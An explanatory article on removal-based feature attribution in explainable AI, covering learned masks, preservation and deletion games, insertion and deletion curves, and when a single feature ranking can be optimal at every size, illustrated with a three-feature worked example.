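# Can deletion and masking show how important each feature is?

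## What do explanations that delete or mask parts of an input measure?

Feature attribution is the study, within explainable AI, of which parts of an input a trained model's prediction depends on. For example, a network that classifies photographs takes in pixels and returns a probability for each class, perhaps 0.9 for "sheep" and 0.05 for "cow", but these probabilities don't show which parts of the picture they depend on. One family of methods deletes or covers part of the photograph, runs the network again, and measures how much the probability changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) counts 26 published methods of this kind, which it calls removal-based explanations. The methods differ in how they remove a part, which output they measure, and how they summarize the results.

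The target model is the trained network under study. Its weights stay fixed, and only the input changes. A feature is any unit of the input that an experimenter can keep or remove, such as a pixel or square patch in a photograph, or a word in a sentence. In *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which describes a tool for inspecting Earth-system models, a feature can be as large as the values of one variable across the whole grid at one time step.

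### Removing a feature

Most models cannot run on an input with holes in it, so something has to stand in for whatever the experimenter takes out. That stand-in is the replacement. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, considered three for images: a constant colour, random noise, and a blurred copy of the picture. They control the replacement with a mask, which holds one number m for each pixel. With a constant colour μ, a pixel of value x becomes

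m · x + (1 − m) · μ

so that m = 1 keeps the pixel and m = 0 replaces it. A binary mask has only these two values. A soft mask allows the values in between, and at m = 0.5 the pixel is an even mixture of the original and the replacement.

Methods that delete part of an input have to put something in its place, and the replacement affects what the experiment measures. A black square is a shape that the network may react to. Blur is gentler, but Covert and colleagues point out that a blurred picture still depends on the pixels it was supposed to lose, and that large, smooth objects such as mountains remain visible. Other methods fill the gap with samples from a generative model, or average the target model's output over values that the missing features take elsewhere in the data. There is no neutral way to delete a pixel, so two methods may give different results for the same picture only because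 they define deletion differently.

The retained score v(S) is the target model's output when only the features in the set S stay and the chosen replacement covers the rest. For a classifier, the output is usually the probability of the class that the model predicted on the full image. The scores for all possible sets contain everything that deletion can reveal about this prediction under this replacement. Nobody can compute them all for a real image, because d features give 2^d sets. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, with each pixel as a feature, the number of sets has more than 15,000 digits. Methods therefore try a small share of the sets and summarize the results.

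With three features there are only eight sets, few enough to write down. The following invented model serves as a running example.

| Features kept | Retained score v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 |
| C | 0.3 |
| A and B | 0.7 |
| A and C | 0.7 |
| B and C | 0.9 |
| A, B and C | 1 |

A could be a patch of a sheep's fleece, and B and C the two halves of its head. The model scores 0.6 with the fleece alone, 0.3 with either half of the head, and 0.9 with the whole head, which is more than the sum of the scores for the two halves. Adding half of the head to the fleece raises the score by only 0.1.

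### Two games with a mask

Rather than delete regions by hand, one can let an optimiser look for the most revealing deletion. Fong and Vedaldi describe two ways to set the task. In the deletion game the optimiser seeks the smallest region whose removal makes the score collapse. In the preservation game it seeks the smallest region that holds the score up when everything else is gone. In terms of the retained score, the two problems are:

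- deletion: choose the set R to remove so that λ|R| + v(everything except R) is as small as possible;
- preservation: choose the set S to keep so that λ|S| − v(S) is as small as possible.

Here |R| and |S| are the numbers of features in R and S, and λ is a penalty per feature that the experimenter sets. Increasing λ gives a smaller region with a weaker effect on the output. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) avoids this trade-off by fixing the area of the mask in advance and searching for the mask of that area with the strongest effect.

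The preservation and deletion games can select different regions. Suppose that the player may choose only one feature in the running example. In the preservation game the best choice is A, which alone retains 0.6, where B or C would retain 0.3. In the deletion game A is the worst choice, because B and C still give 0.9 without it, while removing B or C lowers the output to 0.7. The choices differ because the preservation game favors evidence that suffices by itself, while the deletion game favors evidence that the rest of the picture cannot make up for. On real images the selected regions also differ in size. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the deletion game generally gives sparser explanations, since fewer pixels have to be removed to destroy the evidence for a class than have to be kept to maintain it.

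Neither game has a quick exact solution, because the best set could be any of the 2^d. Fong and Vedaldi therefore let the mask take values between 0 and 1 and improve it by gradient descent, taking 300 small steps in the direction that lowers the objective. Without further constraints, the optimiser found patterns that lowered the score but had little to do with what the network uses on ordinary photographs. In one photograph it drew structured swirls along the rim of a cup, and in another it put sharp artefacts into the sky instead of deleting the pole that it should have found. To counter this, Fong and Vedaldi used a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells scaled up to the size of the image, penalised abrupt changes in it, and applied small random shifts during the optimisation. A learned mask is thus a compromise between the retained score and some assumptions about what a sensible region looks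 like.

### A set, a ranking, or scores

Such an experiment can produce one of three kinds of result, which are hard to tell apart on a coloured heat map.

A set explanation only names a group of relevant features, but anyone can check it with a single run of the model, by removing the group or keeping only the group and looking at the output. For a picture of a plate labelled "chocolate sauce", Fong and Vedaldi found that their learned mask picked out the spoon instead of the expected jar of sauce. When they covered each object by hand, covering the spoon lowered the score more. They guessed that the training pictures for that class contain more spoons than jars, which seemed to hold when they looked through some of them. The same kind of check can refute an explanation. A competing method highlighted the back bumper in a picture of a truck, but blocking out the bumper raised the truck score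 from 0.717 to 0.850.

A ranking orders all features from most to least important, without magnitudes. It suits users who can examine only a limited number of features when that number isn't known in advance. A radiologist with time to examine five regions can take the first five, and a colleague with more time can take the first twenty. An unranked set of twelve relevant regions would not suit either of them well. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) criticize earlier versions of their own approach, in which a second network learns to produce masks, because those masks cannot reliably identify the k most important features for a given k.

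Scores go further and give each feature a magnitude. The best-known version is SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which assigns each feature an effect so that the effects sum to approximately the model's output. A user can conclude from such scores that two patches account for half of a prediction, or that one word outweighs the next three combined. In the running example, the obvious candidates are the retained scores of the single features, which are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. These sum to 1.2, but the full output is 1. Anyone who wants scores that add up must decide how to divide the features' joint effects among them, and the table alone does not determine how to do that.

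Rankings and scores both express degrees of importance, but they support different conclusions. Møller and colleagues make this distinction for their new method. Its map gives every feature a number, but only the order of the numbers is meaningful, and the gaps between them do not reflect how far the classifier's output would fall.

Many uses of these explanations don't require graded importance scores. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) shows a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50, a widely used classifier, also detected a cow. The importance map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, which suggests that the training data contained few black sheep. RISE produces graded maps, but an ungraded set of important pixels would have worked nearly as well for this diagnosis, because the user mainly needed to know which animal was responsible.

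### Insertion and deletion curves

One can test a set of features by deleting it, and a ranking by deleting its features one after another. Petsiuk and colleagues based two measures on the ranking test, and both have since become standard. For the deletion curve, they start from the full image, remove the most important pixels first, and plot the probability of the class as they go. If the ranking is good, the probability drops early, so a small area under the curve is good. For the insertion curve, they start from a blank or heavily blurred image and add pixels, again with the most important first. The probability should then rise early, so a large area is good.

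Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, give the cleanest formulas. Let N be the number of features and T(k) the k features at the top of the ranking. The binary mask that keeps exactly these is the top-k mask. Then

- insertion area = the mean of v(T(k)) over k = 1, 2, …, N;
- deletion area = the mean of v(everything except T(k)) over k = 1, 2, …, N.

For the running example and the ranking A, B, C, the two curves pass through these points:

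| Features moved | Present during insertion | Output | Left during deletion | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | A, B, C | 1 |
| 1 | A | 0.6 | B, C | 0.9 |
| 2 | A, B | 0.7 | C | 0.3 |
| 3 | A, B, C | 1 | none | 0 |

The insertion area is (0.6 + 0.7 + 1) / 3, or about 0.77, and the deletion area is (0.9 + 0.3 + 0) / 3 = 0.4. The reverse ranking C, B, A does worse on both, with 0.73 for insertion and 0.43 for deletion. Petsiuk and colleagues also count the starting point of each curve. With straight lines drawn between the points, that changes the areas for A, B, C to 0.60 for insertion and 0.57 for deletion, but it shifts the areas of every other ranking by the same amounts, so comparisons between rankings don't change. On real images the insertion and deletion areas are further apart. For the four methods they compared on ResNet50, deletion areas ran from 0.11 to 0.14 and insertion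 areas from 0.66 to 0.73.

The order of deletion is easy to get wrong. The standard curve removes the most important features first, so in the table it tests {B, C} and {C}, while insertion tests {A} and {A, B}. The formula in Møller and colleagues removes the top-ranked features last, so deletion tests the same sets as insertion in reverse order. If both use the same replacement, the area under the deletion curve adds no information.

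In practice, insertion and deletion rarely use the same replacement. Petsiuk and colleagues insert pixels into a blurred image, because a region pasted onto a plain canvas has sharp edges that can look like an object, so an oval region might be classified as a balloon. For deletion they use a constant colour, since a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred spot from its surroundings. A published pair of areas therefore usually rests on two different versions of v, while the running example uses one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of the field, warns that both curves depend on what the experimenter inserts features into and puts in place of deleted ones.

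Petsiuk and colleagues argue against judging a map by whether it looks right to people, because people mark the object and the model may have relied on something else. If a classifier recognises a car partly by the road beneath it, an accurate map includes the road, but a test against a hand-drawn box around the car would count that as an error. The curves need no human annotation. The reasoning behind them, which *GNN-VIEW* gives for its own deletion tests, is that if the top-ranked inputs drive the prediction, removing them first should change the output more, and sooner, than any other order would. It is harder to say how much a good area under the curve proves.

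The formulas for both areas use only the order of the features, as Schinagl and colleagues observe, so scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for A, B and C get the same areas as scores of 100, 2 and 1. The curves can therefore be used to evaluate a ranking, but not the sizes of the scores. They are also awkward to apply to a set of features, because a binary mask gives every kept feature the same value and the order has to come from a tie-breaking rule.

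Researchers disagree about whether a learned mask can show how important each feature is or only whether it is relevant. Covert and colleagues treat a selected set of features as a coarse attribution, in which each feature is either important or not. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats the values of a learned mask as attribution scores and lists their continuous range among the advantages of mask learning. Møller and colleagues hold that the earlier masks in their line of work, including soft ones, show whether a feature is important but not how important it is compared with others.

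## Why does a learned binary mask not rank the features it keeps?

A binary mask sorts features into only two groups, the kept and the removed, and all the features within a group are tied. The search that produces the mask does not rank them either, because the optimiser compares whole sets of pixels, and its objective does not depend on which pixel in a set contributes most.

### The terms of the objective

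Many learned masks go back to Fong and Vedaldi, whose optimiser for the deletion game minimises a sum of three terms:

λ₁ · amount deleted + λ₂ · roughness + class score on the masked image

The amount deleted is the sum of 1 − m over all pixels, which for a binary mask is simply the number of deleted pixels. Covert and colleagues point out that the sum stands in for this count, just as the soft mask stands in for a binary one. Gradient descent needs the substitution, because a count of deleted pixels doesn't change when m moves from 0.4 to 0.3. The roughness adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, each raised to the third power. The counterpart for the preservation game, as a quantity to maximise, is

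v(S) − λ₁ · |S| − λ₂ · roughness of S

Some later methods use a penalty on mask values between 0 and 1, with or without the roughness term.

With only the score term, the mask would keep the entire input, which has the highest score of the eight sets in the running example. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, saw this happen when they trained a mask network together with a classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Without the term that controls mask size, the masks were almost uniformly white and kept nearly everything.

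The size term applies the same penalty for every feature the mask keeps. A feature that raises the score by slightly more than this penalty gets a mask value of 1, and so does one that raises it by ten times as much.

The roughness term depends on where a pixel lies in the picture. Fong and Vedaldi usually set λ₁ to 0.0001 and λ₂ to 0.01. Suppose a deleted region has a single undeleted pixel in the middle. Deleting that pixel adds 0.0001 to the size term and subtracts at least 0.01 from the roughness term, so it lowers the objective even if the model ignores the pixel. A mask can therefore include pixels of no importance, with the same value as the decisive ones.

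A mask could distinguish between two features it keeps only by giving them different values, and a penalty on intermediate values removes that option. Researchers also choose how heavily to weight each of these penalties. For a test on locating objects, Fong and Vedaldi made the weight on the size penalty ten times larger than usual.

### One mask for three different models

With a price of 0.2 per feature and no roughness term, the eight sets of the running example compare as follows.

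| Features kept | Retained score | Price | Score minus price |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A and B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| A and C | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| B and C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The best mask keeps B and C, the two halves of the sheep's head, so its values for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 1. These values don't show that A, the fleece, came close to being kept. A mask that keeps only A reaches 0.4, and so does one that keeps all three, because adding A to B and C raises the score by 0.1 but adds a penalty of 0.2.

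If the model instead ignored A completely, every set would score the same with A as without it, and the best set would still be {B, C}, at 0.5. The mask therefore gives the same 0 to a feature that was nearly selected and to a feature that has no effect.

The kept features have the same problem. If we change the original table so that B alone scores 0.6 and C alone scores only 0.1, {B, C} still has the highest objective, at 0.5, and no other set gets above 0.4. The mask is therefore still 0, 1, 1, although a user who had to give up one half of the head should clearly give up C.

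Even a coarse ranking of B and C above A is doubtful in the original example, because B is in the set only thanks to C. By itself, B reaches 0.1 in the last column, far below A. The optimiser selected B and C because the pair scores best at this sparsity setting, so their selection doesn't show that each one matters more than A.

### Masks from a second network

Fong and Vedaldi run a new optimisation for every picture. In *Finding NEM-U*, Møller, Igel and colleagues (2024) instead train a second network to predict the mask. They call the general scheme Neural Explanation Masks (NEM), and NEM-U is the version based on the U-Net, a network design for dividing images into regions. A U-Net has an encoder, which compresses the image into representations at several levels of detail, and a decoder, which turns these into a full-resolution map. In NEM-U, the encoder is the target model with its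 weights frozen, and training changes only the decoder. A trained NEM-U produces a mask in 0.002 seconds, compared with about two seconds for RELAX, an earlier method that uses randomised masks on each image.

NEM-U explains a representation, meaning the list of numbers that the target model computes for an image, so it can also explain models that don't output classes. The loss compares representations by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It has three parts:

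- the similarity between the representations of the masked and the full image, with a weight of 1.5 and a minus sign, so that training increases it;
- the size of the mask, with a weight of 1;
- a term that should push the mask values towards 0 or 1.

NEM-U multiplies each pixel by its mask value, so a mask of 0.5 everywhere halves the size penalty but only dims the picture, without selecting anything. To prevent this, Møller and colleagues add a third term, which is meant to penalise masks when the masked image and its complement, which contains whatever the mask removed, have similar representations in the target model. With 0.5 everywhere, the two images are identical. If the mask separates an object cleanly from its background, they should look quite different to the model. The penalty is meant to apply mainly once the masked image is already close to the original.

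The printed formula does the opposite. Its third term is minus the product of two similarities, one between the masked image and its complement and the other between the masked image and the full image. For the uniformly dimmed picture, the masked image and its complement have a similarity of 1, so the term lowers the loss when the masked and full images have a positive similarity. Some of the published masks are close to binary, so the error is probably only in the printed signs.

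Møller and colleagues chose the weights of 1.5 and 1 by eye, because these values gave sparse, coherent masks on validation images for all the models they explained. This is a reasonable way to make masks readable, but it means that whether a pixel is kept depends partly on what looked right to the researchers. It may also depend on the training images. NEM-U produced much denser masks on COCO than on VOC (both standard photograph collections), and the paper suggests that differences between the datasets are the reason.

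Møller and colleagues conclude that a NEM-U explanation is best viewed as "an unordered subset of the input features". They contrast this kind of explanation with additive feature explanations, their term for maps that rank the contributions of all individual features. They use "additive" loosely, to include methods such as RISE whether or not their scores add up to the model's output.

NEMt, a successor from 2025, produces fast explanations for models of medical images. It also predicts a mask directly, and Møller and colleagues (2026) class it among the set explanations. They add that all the earlier NEM methods require the user to choose a trade-off between an explanation's accuracy and its complexity.

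One can avoid the size penalty by fixing the number of features. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, do this with a method known as L2X. For a given k, one network, the selector, chooses k features of each input. The aim is to choose those with the highest mutual information with the target model's output, that is, those that reduce uncertainty about the output the most. Because mutual information is hard to compute, L2X trains a second network, the predictor, to guess the output from the selected features alone. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) writes the quantity that both networks maximise as the average over inputs and selections of

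Σ p(y | x) · log q(y | x with the unselected features set to 0)

where the sum runs over the classes y, p is the target model's probability and q the predictor's. The better the predictor can reproduce the target model's probabilities from the selection, the higher this quantity.

L2X still gives no order, because the objective scores the selection as a whole. If L2X used the retained scores of the running example with k = 2, it would choose B and C and leave them tied. Its scores also differ in kind from v(S), because the target model never runs on the reduced input during training. A predictor that has learned to work with a few words or pixels may extract more information from them than the target model would. In the original experiments k ranged from 4 to 10, and Møller and colleagues know of no tests with larger values, although a photograph has tens of thousands of pixels.

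Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, claim an advantage over L2X on this point. Their method removes one patch at a time and measures how the prediction changes. They argue, correctly, that L2X's selections cannot supply such scores. They also argue that the scores solve L2X's selection problem, presumably because one can take the k highest, but this fails when features work together. In the running example, removing one feature at a time favours B or C, although A is the best single feature to keep.

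### Whole objects and decisive parts

Ties among the pixels a mask keeps do more harm when the mask keeps more than the few that matter most. Yi and colleagues report that learned masks tend to cover the entire object. In a picture of a car, they write, mask-based methods cover the whole car, while methods that remove one patch at a time give high scores only to the most salient parts, such as the wheels. They say this in an appendix, after describing the penalties that force masks to cluster together and suppress fine detail. If they are right, a user who sees a car-shaped mask cannot tell whether the wheels alone would have been enough for the model's prediction.

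The researchers who observed this did not measure it, and they were proposing a rival method. Fong and Vedaldi's examples suggest the opposite. Their deletion game masks covered only the face of a Pekinese dog and the upper half of a truck, and they present leaving out non-essential parts as a strength of the approach. The deletion game tends to produce smaller regions, which may explain some of the difference.

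The mask may also depend on the target model. The NEM-U paper shows masks for several target models on one picture of animals. The mask for a model trained on labelled images concentrates on the ears and face of one animal, while the mask for a model trained with DINO, which needs no labels, covers all the animals completely. A mask that covers a whole object can therefore correctly describe what preserves the representation without showing which part of the object contributes most.

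### The case for sets

A user can check a set of features with a single run of the model. *Finding NEM-U* lists this quick check among the benefits of set explanations, along with an argument by Kolek and co-authors that sets suit inputs whose single features mean little, such as the pixels of a photograph. A search can also make the set minimal, as in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, which finds the smallest smooth mask that reaches a chosen output level. Scores for individual features don't guarantee what the model will output when those features appear together.

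Two papers from August 2026 argue that masks should be binary, or nearly so. Formby and colleagues want to show which regions suffice for a prediction. Their system masks each image, replaces the removed regions with noise of matching brightness and contrast, and classifies the result. If the classifier still gives the right answer, the visible region was sufficient for that answer. They argue that penalizing the sum of the mask values would not work, because the network can lower this penalty by dimming the image uniformly. Their penalty instead pulls the distribution of mask values towards a distribution with most of its weight near 0 and 1.

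On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy fell slightly, from 70.2 percent for an ordinary classifier to 68.0 percent for the masked images. The drop was larger on CIFAR-100, from 75.5 to 67.0 percent. The classifier also makes a second prediction from the unmasked image, and a disagreement between the two predictions suggests that something outside the mask contributed. However, Formby and colleagues train the classifier and the mask together, so the guarantee applies only to a classifier that has learned to work with masked images, not to a target model whose weights were fixed beforehand.

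XSEC, the system in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026), detects threats such as malicious PDF files from lists of measurements, which might include the number of links in a file. Multiplying that number by a mask value of 0.5 halves it, which does not tell an analyst whether the link count is relevant. XSEC therefore penalises every mask value m by the square of m · (1 − m), which is 0 when m is 0 or 1 and highest at 0.5. Møller and colleagues similarly note that a model may be unable to process a partly masked word.

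The argument is sound, but an experimenter who uses a binary mask still has to choose a replacement value for the removed features. XSEC replaces a removed link count with 0. A real file can also have no links, so a classifier may treat the 0 as evidence.

XSEC reports graded importance by combining several binary masks. It learns several typical patterns, called prototypes, for each class, and a binary mask for each prototype. To explain a prediction, it multiplies the mask of each best-matching prototype by the strength of the match and adds up the results. If two prototypes match with strengths of 3 and 1, a feature in both masks gets 4 and a feature only in the first gets 3. Features that occur in exactly the same masks remain tied. These grades show how well the input matched the prototypes that use a feature, not how much the output would change without that feature.

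### Sorting a mask anyway

Many masks described as sets still contain intermediate values, so their features can be sorted by value. *Finding NEM-U* evaluates such masks using boxes that people drew around the objects in each picture. Relevance mass is the share of the total mask value that falls inside the boxes, and NEM-U had the highest share for all four target models on both datasets. Relevance rank takes as many top-ranked pixels as the boxes contain and measures the share that lie inside. RELAX was ahead on rank in all eight comparisons. For a classifier trained with labels, on VOC images, NEM-U scored 0.823 on mass and RELAX 0.599, while on rank NEM-U scored 0.691 and RELAX 0.719.

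Møller and colleagues interpret this as a weakness in ranking and suggest that the sparseness of the masks contributed to it. They also say they know of no measure that compares the two kinds of explanation fairly. Relevance rank is a weak test of order because it ignores the order of the pixels within the selected group and has the same weakness as any test against hand-drawn boxes.

Formby and colleagues sorted their nearly binary masks in a test that does involve the model. They drew insertion and deletion curves for 500 ImageNet images and compared them with curves for occlusion, a method that slides a patch across the image and records how far the output falls. The occlusion curves were steeper at first, and the mask overtook occlusion only after about 20 percent of the pixels. The areas under the insertion curves were almost equal, at 57.5 percent for the mask and 57.2 percent for occlusion.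 One would expect this pattern from a mask that finds a good region but contains little information about which part of it should come first.

NEMt's results are more uneven. In their 2026 paper, Møller and colleagues sorted its masks and subtracted the deletion area from the insertion area, so a higher score is better. NEMt averaged 0.423 over four image classifiers, and RISE, which is designed to produce graded maps, averaged 0.422. NEMt scored far higher than RISE on the classifier ConvNeXt (0.440 against 0.253) but far lower on VGG16, an older network (0.304 against 0.532).

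A mask trained to select a set of features can thus contain a usable ranking, but the quality of that ranking varies widely between target models. This is consistent with Møller and colleagues' conclusion that no earlier NEM method can "reliably determine the k most important features".

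## When can one ranking be right for every number of features?

A user can stop reading a ranking after any number of features. To be right for every user, it must therefore have the best single feature in first place, the best pair in the first two places, and so on. Let S\*(n) be the best set of n features, meaning the one with the highest retained score among all sets of that size. Møller and colleagues show that one ranking can be right at every size if each best set lies inside the next larger one:

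S\*(1) ⊂ S\*(2) ⊂ … ⊂ S\*(N)

This property is nestedness. Møller and colleagues call it monotonicity, but elsewhere that word usually means that adding a feature never lowers the score. *Less is More* (2025), which ranks regions of an input, uses the word in the usual sense. Neither property implies the other. In the running example, every added feature raises the score, but the best single feature is A and the best pair is {B, C}, so the best sets are not nested. A model that adds up a fixed contribution from each feature has nested best sets even when some features lower the score.

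### The proof

The theorem is that if the best sets are nested, the first n features in the ranking with the largest insertion area form S\*(n), for every n. The proof has four steps.

1. Nested best sets define a ranking. Put the only member of S\*(1) first, then the feature that S\*(2) adds, then the one that S\*(3) adds, and continue to the end. The first n features are then exactly S\*(n).
2. The first n features of any other ranking are also a set of size n, so they cannot score more than v(S\*(n)).
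3. The insertion area is the mean of these scores over all sizes. No ranking can therefore exceed the mean of the best scores, and the ranking from step 1 reaches it.
4. A ranking that falls short at one size cannot make up for it at another, because it never exceeds the best score anywhere. Every ranking with the largest area must therefore match the best score at every size.

Møller and colleagues assume a single best set of each size to keep the notation simple. If several sets tie, one ranking can still be right for every size if we can choose a best set of each size so that each one contains all the smaller ones.

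Conversely, if the first n features of some ranking are a best set for every n, then those best sets are nested, because the first n features are always among the first n + 1. So a single ranking can be right at every size exactly when there are nested best sets, one of each size.

### Models with nested best sets

In an additive model every feature contributes a fixed amount, whatever else is present:

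v(S) = constant + the sum of w(j) over all features j in S

The best set of n features consists of the n features with the largest contributions. The best set of n + 1 adds the feature with the next largest contribution, so the best sets are nested.

Some models with interactions also qualify. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, consider models that apply an increasing function to an additive score. Logistic regression, for example, passes a weighted sum of its inputs through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. The curve makes each feature's effect on the probability depend on the other features, but it never changes which of two sets of features scores higher. So ranking features by their contributions to the score still gives the largest insertion area.

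Economists have studied a wider class of cases. *An Algorithm for the Assignment Game Beyond Additive Valuations* (2024) deals with buyers who treat goods as gross substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one good never makes them want less of another. For such buyers, adding the most valuable remaining item at each step gives the best bundle of every size. A model can behave like this if its features come in groups of duplicates and only the strongest feature present in each group counts. The model isn't additive, because a second copy adds nothing, but the best sets are still nested. You can build them by adding the strongest feature of each group, starting with the strongest group, and then the leftover copies in any order.

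Møller and colleagues describe additivity as the assumption that a linear combination of features can approximate the model's output. This assumption is too weak to support their conclusion, because a small approximation error can change which of two nearly tied sets is better. SHAP assigns additive scores to the features of any model, including the one in the running example, whose best sets are not nested.

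### What goes wrong with three features

B and C are interchangeable in the running example, which leaves three rankings to compare. The table lists each ranking's scores along the insertion curve and the standard deletion curve, which removes the top-ranked features first.

| Ranking | Insertion | Sum | Deletion | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.6, 0.7, 1 | 2.3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0 | 1.2 |
| B, A, C | 0.3, 0.7, 1 | 2.0 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 1.0 |
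| B, C, A | 0.3, 0.9, 1 | 2.2 | 0.7, 0.6, 0 | 1.3 |

The ranking A, B, C has the largest insertion area, but its top pair scores 0.7, while the pair {B, C} scores 0.9. Ranking B and C first gives the best pair, but then the top feature scores 0.3 instead of 0.6. No ranking gives both the best single feature and the best pair, because the best pair doesn't include A.

Which ranking is better depends on how often users stop at each size. The insertion area gives all sizes equal weight. If users stopped at two features more than 1.5 times as often as at one feature, the ranking B, C, A would give them a higher score on average. When the best sets are nested, the same ranking scores highest under any positive weights.

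A drops out of the best pair because C adds 0.6 to B, while A adds only 0.4. In this example, that result depends on two interactions. B and C together score 0.3 more than the sum of their separate scores, and A overlaps with each of them, so A and B together score 0.2 less than their sum. Without the overlap, {A, B} would tie with {B, C} at 0.9, and without the bonus, {B, C} would score 0.6, which is less than {A, B}.

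In other cases either kind of interaction is enough. *General Bounds for Incremental Maximization* (Bernstein, Disser and Groß, 2017) studies projects that are built one piece at a time and should be as useful as possible at every stage. One example is a flow network in which a valuable route carries nothing until both of its links exist. In terms of features, suppose that A alone scores a tiny amount ε, while B and C score 0 separately and 1 together. A ranking that starts with A scores at most ε after two features, when 1 was possible. A ranking that starts with B or C scores 0 after one feature, when ε was possible. Every ranking can therefore score an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible score at one of the two sizes.

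The ratio exaggerates the loss in this example, because starting with B gives up only ε of output. The loss is substantial if A alone scores 0.5. A ranking that starts with A then scores 0.5 instead of 1 at size two, and one that starts with B scores 0 instead of 0.5 at size one.

Overlap alone can also prevent the best sets of features from being nested. *Incremental Submodular Maximization* (Bienkowski, Blikstad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using a grid of five rows and four columns. The features are the five rows, which cover four cells each, and two of the columns, which cover five cells each. A set's score is the number of cells it covers, so features can overlap but can't make each other more useful. The best pair is the two columns, which cover ten cells, and the best set of five is the five rows, which cover all twenty. No ranking achieves both, because one that starts with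 the two columns covers only sixteen cells after five features, and any other covers at most eight after two. An image classifier could behave similarly if a few large regions gave a rough idea of the object and many smaller ones together showed all of it.

### How much a single ranking can lose

The grid also shows a limit on how good a ranking can be in general. Whichever features come first, the ranking reaches no more than 80 percent of the best score for at least one of sizes two and five. Bienkowski and colleagues prove that some ranking reaches at least 73 percent of the best score at every size if the score is monotone in the usual sense and submodular, which means that a feature never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. The older guarantee, for the greedy method that always adds the feature with the largest immediate gain, is 63 percent.

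Bernstein and colleagues allow a wider class of scores and guarantee about 38 percent. Adding features must never lower the score, and two sets together must never score more than the sum of their separate scores. Every set must also contain a feature whose removal lowers the set's score by no more than its average score per feature. These conditions exclude value that appears only when certain features are combined.

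These guarantees give little assurance about a neural network. The running example fails the conditions of both papers, because B and C score 0.9 together but only 0.3 each separately. Real classifiers can fail monotonicity too, as with the picture of a truck whose score rose when its bumper was covered. *Less is More* assumes neither monotonicity nor submodularity for its own score. The 73 percent guarantee mainly proves that a good ranking exists. The procedure behind it needs the best set of every size as input, and someone who already had those sets could use the one of the right size.

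### Are insertion and deletion equivalent?

Møller and colleagues extend their theorem to deletion by arguing that the two curves are equivalent when they use the same replacement. The equivalence holds for the curve in their formula, which removes the top-ranked features last, but not for the standard curve that their text describes.

In the table above, the ranking A, B, C has the largest insertion area. The ranking B, A, C is best for deletion because it has the smallest deletion area, but it is the worst of the three for insertion.

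Standard deletion also has a nestedness condition. A set of n features is the most damaging if removing it leaves the lowest score of any set of that size. If the most damaging sets are nested, the ranking with the smallest deletion area is right at every size. The proof is the same as before, with lowest scores in place of highest ones. In the running example, the sets are nested because removing B leaves 0.7, the lowest score after one removal, and removing A as well leaves 0.3, the lowest after two. So a model can have a ranking that is right at every size for deletion even if it has no such ranking for insertion.

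Hama and colleagues explain the difference with a formula. They split the score into a part for each group of features, which counts only when the whole group is present. In the running example the parts are 0.6 for A, 0.3 each for B and C, 0.3 for the pair {B, C}, −0.2 for each pair that contains A, and −0.1 for all three together. Leaving out the starting point of each curve, and with a score of 0 when no feature is present, the sums in the table are

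- insertion: the sum over all groups of (N + 1 − rank of the group's last member) × the group's part;
- deletion: the sum over all groups of (rank of the group's first member − 1) × the group's part.

A group's contribution counts only while all its members are present, so insertion adds it with the last member and deletion removes it with the first. An insertion ranking therefore has to place both B and C near the top to gain their bonus of 0.3 early. A deletion ranking has to place only one of them there, because removing B already removes the bonus. After that, removing A causes a larger drop than removing C.

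In an additive model, only single features have parts, so each feature is both the first and the last member of its group. The same ranking is therefore best for both the insertion and deletion curves, and this also holds for logistic regression. Nested sets alone don't guarantee that one ranking is best for both curves. Suppose we change the running example so that {A, B} scores 0.9 and {B, C} scores 0.8. The best sets are then nested, and so are the most damaging sets, but the best insertion ranking is A, B, C and the best deletion ranking is B, A, C.

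The two curves disagree for the same reason as the preservation and deletion games. One tests whether features are sufficient, and the other tests whether they are necessary. *Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) treats necessity and sufficiency as separate criteria for the order of features in a map. Møller and colleagues combine the two curves by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. In the running example, with the standard curves and a single replacement, this measure favours A, B, C, whose sums differ by 1.1, compared with 1.0 and 0.9 for the other rankings. B, A, C would still be more useful to someone who wants to know what to remove.

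### Does every importance map assume nestedness?

A single graded map requires nested best sets only when someone reads its top n features as the best set of n. A map of how far the output falls when each feature is removed is a correct record of N experiments, whether or not the best sets are nested. Møller and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that anyone who presents a single graded map implicitly assumes nesting. They reason that without this assumption, one would have to report a different map for each number of features.

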